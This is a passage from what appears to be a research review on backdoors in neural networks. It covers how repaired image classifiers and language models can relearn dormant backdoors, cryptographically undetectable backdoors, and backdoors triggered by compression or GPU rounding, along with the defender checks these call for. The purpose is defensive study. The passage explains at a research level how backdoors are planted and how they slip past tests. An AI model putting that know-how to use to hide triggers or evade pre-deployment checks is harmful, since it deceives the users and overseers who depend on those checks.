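| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2% | 4.6% |

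Five repairs appeared to work almost perfectly, but the repaired networks relearned the backdoor from a few images. Exact purification, which fine-tunes the network on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, produced a network that resisted relearning as well as a clean one did. Complete removal therefore seems possible, at least for a defender who has the trigger.

BTI-DBF does something similar with reconstructed triggers and failed the test. Evidently, a reconstruction can be good enough to lower ASR to 1.5% and still leave most of the head start in place. NNoculation could have the same problem, because its second repair also uses reconstructed triggers. Its reconstructions are based on real triggered inputs and may be more accurate, but an ASR of 0% doesn't show whether they are accurate enough to remove the head start.

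Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each repair moves the weights. They mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks in different proportions:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W(backdoored) + t · W(repaired)

For most repair methods, mixing the repaired network's weights with the backdoored network's raised the attack success rate above 20% once the backdoored network contributed more than about half. After exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until that share exceeded 80%. Most methods seem to stop soon after the attack fails, when the weights are still close to those of a network with a working backdoor.

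Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the repair further. At each training step, the defender temporarily moves the weights part of the way back towards the backdoored network, calculates the update that would correct the network's errors there, and applies that update to the current weights:

W ← W − η · ∇L(W + ρ · (W₀ − W) ÷ ‖W₀ − W‖)

*W₀* is the backdoored network, η is the learning rate and ρ is the length of the step back. Some of the training images contain triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF. With PAM, ASR after retraining fell to 4.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. However, Min and colleagues used ρ = 0.9 for two of the attacks and 0.5 for the other two, and a defender who does not know the attack can't match ρ to it. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed limit, a form of accuracy budget.

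They also built a query-based attack that alters triggered images. Some alterations can mislead any classifier, so they selected ones that did not work on an exactly purified network. These raised ASR on repaired networks by an average of 66 points and had little effect on clean networks. This is better evidence of dormant backdoors than the results from the altered triggers above, which also had a high success rate on clean networks.

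### Newer repairs tested for recovery

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a repair to account for relearning. It builds on catastrophic forgetting, a known problem in which training a network on a new task can make it forget an old one. They argue that to make a network forget a backdoor, the new task should overlap as much as possible with the backdoor and as little as possible with normal classification.

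Like I-BAU, BI-BAU trains the network on altered images with correct labels. It chooses alterations that push an image's internal representation towards the backdoor while preserving its ordinary content. Two further penalties steer changes towards weights that matter for the backdoor and away from those that matter for clean images.

They compared it with earlier repairs using ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages for some of the methods. The ideal repair has access to real triggered images.

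| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining | ASR under query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Ideal repair | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

On average, BI-BAU came close to the ideal repair, but clean accuracy fell by about six points. It was weakest against two clean-label attacks, whose ASRs rose back to 33.8% and 20.9% after retraining. On a vision transformer, the average ASR after retraining was 19.3%, and accuracy fell by eight points.

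PAM did much worse here than in its developers' tests. After retraining, the BadNets attack success rate rose back to 58.1%, compared with 3.9% in Min and colleagues' experiments. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute this to PAM's dependence on BTI-DBF, which is poor at reconstructing triggers that resemble ordinary image features. That explanation is plausible for some of the ten attacks but less so for a BadNets patch, so differences in settings probably contributed.

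Even the ideal repair, which trains on the real trigger, did badly in one case: against Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, ASR returned to 70.8% after retraining, while BI-BAU kept it at 11.6%. Either the repair left much of the backdoor in place, or the retraining was enough to teach it again from scratch. Retraining a clean network in the same way would help show which.

### Language models

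Retraining a large language model from scratch is so expensive that a user who finds a backdoor will usually want to repair the model instead. It is also harder to tell whether a repair has worked on a language model, because the model can give many answers that are neither what the attacker wanted nor useful.

Suppose a trigger makes a model reply "I cannot help with that" to every request. After a repair, it replies "Sorry, I'm unable to assist" instead. A tester who searches for the exact original sentence would record an ASR of 0%, although the trigger still stops the model from doing its job. One solution is to judge the quality of the answers and compare prompts with and without the trigger:

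share of usefulness lost = 1 − (good answers with trigger ÷ good answers without trigger)

If the model answers 70 of 100 ordinary prompts well but only 28 of the same prompts with the trigger, the trigger has reduced the number of good answers by 60%. This drop plays the same role as robust accuracy for image classifiers, except that a person or another model must judge which answers are good. The tester should also check that the repair has not reduced the number of good answers to ordinary prompts, since a model that answers equally badly with and without the trigger would show a drop of 0%.

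#### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

Most repairs for language models require either the trigger or a clean model for comparison. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) investigated whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Each backdoor made the output French, German, positive, negative, upper case, lower case, or one of two fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

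To remove one backdoor, the researchers continued training the model on ordinary web text and inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples without changing the text after it, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. The training took 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They then tested every trigger on 1,000 new samples.

In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Control training on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result. In most models, removing a backdoor left scores on three general benchmarks within about a point of the control scores. In the larger Gaperon model, removing a lower-case backdoor added at a later stage of training also weakened language-switching backdoors that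 had been there since the original training.

The main exceptions were the two fixed-sentence backdoors, which kept an average ASR near 100% after the removal of other types of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor carried over to a second when it changed the model's internal activity in much the same way as removing the second directly would have. In the larger Llama model, the distance between these two changes had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the second backdoor's remaining ASR. A defender can't calculate this distance for an unknown backdoor because the calculation requires its trigger.

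Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the similar form of the triggers may have made the task easier, because the models could have learned to ignore any string of three odd words. When they changed one trigger to a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, though removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. Their scoring would also count near misses as failed attacks, such as "MY NAME IS ROBERT" or an answer in capitals with a single lower-case letter. They did not test whether the suppressed backdoors came back after further training.

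Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant their own backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor at the same time. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that a similar method, adapted from image classification, failed on a retriever, a model that selects documents for an AI search agent. The planted backdoor reached a success rate of 100% and then fell to 0% on the training examples, but the original backdoor persisted. A defender who checked only the planted backdoor would have had no sign that the original remained. The paper leaves open whether a version designed for retrievers would work better.

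#### Relearning needs a clean comparison

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that fit a language model to a particular task. Their first repair removed one direction from the output of each part of the adapter, which cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 prompts. They then trained the repaired model on five poisoned examples, and ASR rose to 100% after one epoch. For most of the other single-round repairs they tested, ASR rose again to between 92% and 100%.

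The original language model, without the adapter, had never contained the backdoor. Its ASR was still 0% after the first epoch but also reached 100% after the second. The repaired models therefore relearned the backdoor only one pass over five examples sooner. Without this control, a two-epoch relearning test would have made every model appear to have a dormant backdoor.

Fu and Gao's improved repair removes more directions and replaces them with directions from a harmless adapter. With this repair, ASR was 0% after one epoch and 25% after two, but it still reached 100% after three. These figures come from only 12 prompts. With 50 prompts and three repeats, ASR after two epochs was 43%.

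*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) has a similar test for models that process both images and text. After Fine-Pruning or pruning by channel Lipschitzness, 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore a high ASR. With OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, ASR rose more slowly. The comparison includes an unrepaired model but no clean one, so it doesn't establish how close OrthoPurify comes to complete removal.

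### Checks after the first repair

An ASR measured before deployment applies only to the weights that were tested, and users often change those weights by fine-tuning a downloaded model on their own data. In Min and colleagues' tests, ten or fewer poisoned images among 1,000 could restore a dormant backdoor. An attacker might get such images into a public dataset without access to the user's model. Fine-tuning can also introduce a backdoor into a model that never had one. Both risks are reasons to repeat the checks after every update.

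Before deployment, a defender can't run a relearning test on an attacker's backdoor, because the test requires knowing the trigger. They could plant a backdoor of their own, test that, and prefer repair methods that make the planted backdoor hard to relearn. The attacker's backdoor might behave differently, however.

After deployment, the defender may collect real triggered inputs. Once someone has labelled them correctly, training the model on them comes close to exact purification, the most reliable repair in the 2024 tests. The defender can also leave some out of training and test the model on them after each update to see whether the backdoor has returned.

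NNoculation quarantines inputs that the repaired and original networks classify differently, so it will miss triggered inputs if later training reactivates the backdoor in the repaired network. The defender can rebuild a filter such as BaDExpert from the updated model, so it doesn't depend on the first repair having lasted.

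## Backdoors that checks before deployment can miss

Cryptography provides the strongest argument that checks before deployment can never be enough. Researchers have used it to build backdoors that no practical test of the model can find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Checks can also miss backdoors that stay inactive while the defender tests the model and start to work only when the user compresses it or runs it on a different machine.

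### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two results about when a client cannot find out whether a model it paid for has a backdoor. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own records, but it also wants to know whether the company can get any application approved by changing a few digits in it.

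The first construction works for any classifier, but assumes that the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an input carries a valid signature, the check overrides the model's answer. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This requires only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which most of modern cryptography also assumes. However, a bank that could read the weights might notice the signature check, because this construction does not try to hide it.

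In the second result, the bank sees all the weights and the training data. The result covers two simple kinds of network, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random neurons. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure but draws the random hidden weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction built into it. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a hard problem. For the first kind of network, it is a lattice problem of the kind that underlies post-quantum encryption. For the second, it is sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few of many coordinates. Most researchers think both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

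Here, "undetectable" means that if a tester is equally likely to receive a backdoored model or an honestly trained one, any efficient test will correctly identify which it is only slightly more than half the time. An efficient test that flagged most backdoored models would therefore flag most honestly trained ones too.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors made by poisoning data, such as ordinary BadNets, are probably detectable, because existing methods can find statistical traces of the poisoned examples. Still, their 2022 result means that passing a test cannot prove a model clean.

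An undetectable backdoor may also give the attacker less of an advantage than it seems to. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than the backdoor.

The bank could try to prevent the backdoor by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a cryptographic proof that the company trained the model as agreed. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training the model. This approach also helps only customers who specify the whole training procedure, not those who rely on the supplier's expertise or download a finished model.

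### Extensions to modern networks

The 2022 result on visible weights covers networks that few people would use today. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA argument to trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The attacker hides a faint signal in the last layers and covers it with random noise. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can distinguish this model from a clean one with only the noise added.

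On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 93.5% and 99.6%. Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, scoring each by the share of backdoored models it flagged minus the share of clean models it flagged. The average score was 0.12, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that ordinary training would not produce the noisy model used for comparison. An honest supplier has no reason to add such noise, and a user who could recognise it might reject the model.

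Another weakness of the backdoor is that it can lower clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-10 scored 86.8% both before and after the noise was added, but the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. Measuring accuracy would therefore distinguish many of the backdoored models from clean ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow wider and doesn't guarantee the result at any particular size. However, a real user has no clean version to compare with, and the vision transformer lost only 0.2 points.

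Fine-tuning for 20 epochs on 1% of the training data reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on a traffic-sign network from 60.8% to 21.9%, but the ASR stayed at 99% or more on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* presents an attack that needs no added noise, but only conjectures that it is undetectable. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and classes. After pruning had lowered clean accuracy by about 5%, the attack success rate was still 44% to 100%. Some of these successes do not depend on the backdoor, since the trigger for making a network classify cars as trucks worked on 91% of images in a clean vision transformer and 95% in the backdoored one. The paper also acknowledges that enough fine-tuning will always remove the backdoor.

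Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a narrower class of networks. Even a test with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing whether a network has a backdoor, and that advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. The first layer must be random and fixed, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Adding the backdoor's secret pattern changes the input substantially but leaves the output almost the same, so an attacker could get nearly the same output from two very different inputs. The theorem does not cover BadNets, which have the opposite effect, such as when a sticker makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

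### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They start from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gets 15% of questions wrong, scattered at random. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for 20 + 57 (77) and 30 − 57 (73, modulo 100). The program then adds 77 and 73 to get 50. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. This works even if the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong.

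Global mitigation applies a similar idea to a whole model to produce a new one. It assumes the inputs are lists of yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely. It also assumes the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which is a weighted sum of products of features in which no weight is very small. Small decision trees are an example of such functions.

The defender queries the supplied model to find out which products matter, then builds a new model by estimating the weights of those products using only the defender's own correctly labelled examples. Because the attacker's model has to be accurate overall, the queries identify the right products whatever backdoor it contains. For some of these functions, this takes less work than training from scratch.

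Local mitigation corrects the answer for one input at a time. The simplest version assumes that the model predicts a number and that the true values are close to a linear function of the input. For each input, the defender:

1. picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input, in such a way that each point alone is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed range;
2. asks the model for its predictions at both points;
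3. extends the line through those predictions to the original input;
4. repeats this several times and takes the median.

An attacker can corrupt the model's answer for the input itself, but corrupting its answers at most random points would make the model visibly inaccurate. Using random points therefore has an advantage over the 2022 paper's suggestion of averaging the model's answers on slightly noisy copies of the input, which an attacker can defeat by corrupting every answer near that input.

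Local mitigation needs no labelled data, and the number of queries per prediction does not grow with the number of features. Learning a linear model from scratch would take at least as many examples as there are features, up to a constant factor. However, local mitigation can magnify errors, so with *n* features, the supplied model must be within δ ÷ 20*n* on almost all inputs to guarantee a corrected answer within δ. For example, if a model predicts house prices from 100 features and the user wants answers within $10,000, the model must usually be within $5, and the real prices must follow a linear formula about as closely. In a second version, errors grow somewhat less if the noise in the true values is not malicious. For polynomial functions, the error grows much faster.

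Global mitigation is a one-time repair made before deployment. Local mitigation works after deployment and adds queries to every prediction, but it has no exposure period, unlike a repair that learns from attacks. Both methods use only the model's answers, so a customer who cannot see the weights could apply them.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary. The defender can check the supplied model's accuracy with a few labelled examples, but generally has to assume that the true labels have the right form. There is no reason to think that the correct class of a photograph is close to a linear function of its pixels, so neither method is ready for a traffic-sign classifier. The results do show that an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed. The cryptographic argument is therefore much stronger against a defender who only inspects models than against one who repairs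 every model as a precaution.

### Backdoors that compression activates

Users often compress a model before putting it on a phone or in a car. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of the weights. Both change the model slightly, and an attacker can train it so that this change activates a backdoor. Yang and colleagues, who developed Logit Margin Repulsion (LMR), call these conditional backdoors. If *f* is the original model, *f*′ the compressed one, *T* the operation that adds the trigger, *y* the correct class and *t* the attacker's target, then:

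f(x) = f(T(x)) = y

f′(x) = y, but f′(T(x)) = t

In one CIFAR-10 network, the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was 0.40% before compression and 99.99% after the user pruned half the weights. Even a tester who had the trigger would have passed the original model. The attacker had prepared it for any pruning rate between 30% and 90%, so they did not need to know which rate the user would choose. Pruning also lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 81.7%, but a user might see that as a normal effect of compression.

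Yang and colleagues repaired the original models, then compressed them and measured the attack success rate. For the second quantized backdoor in the table, the attacker trained the model on a clean network's predictions instead of the usual labels.

| Defence | Quantized | Quantized, trained on predictions | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 84.0% | 8.5% | 83.0% |
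| Neural Attention Distillation | 1.1% | 19.7% | 27.3% |
| I-BAU | 10.2% | 10.3% | 76.2% |
| EFRAP | 0.6% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| LMR | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

EFRAP was designed for quantization and changes how the weights are rounded. It works well there but did nothing against the pruned backdoor, and an ordinary BadNets attack still succeeded 96.1% of the time. LMR worked against all three, perhaps because it lowers the target class's score by a wide margin, which small changes to the weights cannot easily reverse. The tests used 8-bit quantization and 50% pruning, so the same margin may not be enough for a model that is compressed more heavily.

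### Backdoors that depend on the hardware

A model can also change its answer without any change to its weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and different graphics processors (GPUs) use different orders. In one calculation whose exact answer is 1, an Nvidia A100 gives about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit differences in how machines round numbers. The attacker chooses an image and adjusts the model until two classes are almost tied for it, so that rounding decides the result. The model then classifies the image correctly on the machine where developers test the model and wrongly on the one that serves customers, even though the image contains no trigger.

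In tests with three ImageNet classifiers on five GPU configurations, the attack succeeded for at least 94% of randomly chosen images for each pair of configurations whose computations differ. The models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. These success rates are measured over attempts to build a backdoor, whereas the usual ASR is measured over triggered inputs, so the two are not comparable. The attack is also much narrower than a BadNet, since it affects only images the attacker picked in advance and became ineffective when one model had to misclassify more than about four of them.

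Möller and colleagues then changed the conditions in which the backdoored models ran:

| Change | Backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Different batch size (number of images processed together) | near 100%, 50%, 20% or 0%, depending on the model and hardware |
| Mixed precision (some calculations use fewer bits) | about 25%, 20% and 10% for the three models |
| One step of fine-tuning on 256 clean images | 6.0%, 0.3% and 0% |
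| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.6%, 0.2% and 0% |

Changing the batch size is an unreliable defence, and mixed precision is only a partial one. Fine-tuning works much better because even a small change to the weights breaks the near tie, but the attacker in these tests had not prepared for it. The measure also favours the defence, because it counts a backdoor as working only if two machines disagree. If fine-tuning made both machines misclassify the image, the defence would count as successful, although developers could at least see the error on their own machine.

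Random noise in the input had little effect up to about 1,000 times the smallest step that the number format can represent, but larger amounts worked. For a value near 1, that threshold is roughly 0.0001, a small fraction of one brightness level in an ordinary photograph, so noise too faint to see might be enough.

### What to test, and when a filter helps

A defender should test the model as it will run, after any compression and with the same number format, batch size and type of hardware. If they compress the model after repairing it, they should repeat the checks on the compressed version. If they planted backdoors to choose the repair settings, they should check for those again too, because a repair that removes a backdoor from the original model may not keep it out of the compressed one. A later change of GPU or number format is a reason to test again, as is fine-tuning.

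Input filters can help against conditional backdoors. Even after compression has activated the backdoor, the attacker still has to put a trigger in the input, and a filter such as STRIP can detect the trigger's effects. The defender must build the filter from the compressed model. BaDExpert, for example, compares copies of the suspect model, and copies of the uncompressed version might contain only the inactive backdoor. A defender who still has the original model could also run both versions and quarantine inputs on which they disagree. Running both would lose much of the benefit of compression, unless the defender did so only for a sample of inputs or for important decisions.

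A filter that searches for a trigger will not stop a hardware-triggered backdoor. STRIP blends the chosen image with others, which removes the near tie, so the image looks normal. Purification would probably work, because blurring and restoring an image changes it far more than the faint noise described above. The defender could also run important inputs on two types of GPU and review any disagreements, which should be rare for a model without a backdoor.

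Whether a defender can recognise attacks that use an undetectable backdoor depends on how the trigger works. The theorems about visible weights do not prove that triggered inputs look normal. In the 2022 constructions with random weights, the attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who sees one input with and without the pattern can copy the pattern. A defender could use such a pair to recognise later attacks. When the trigger is a signature, it differs for each input, and seeing old signatures does not help anyone produce a new one. A repair that tries to learn a common trigger from quarantined inputs would therefore not find one. Rounding the loan amount might destroy a signature hidden in its last digits, but an attacker who expected this could encode the signature so that it survives small changes.
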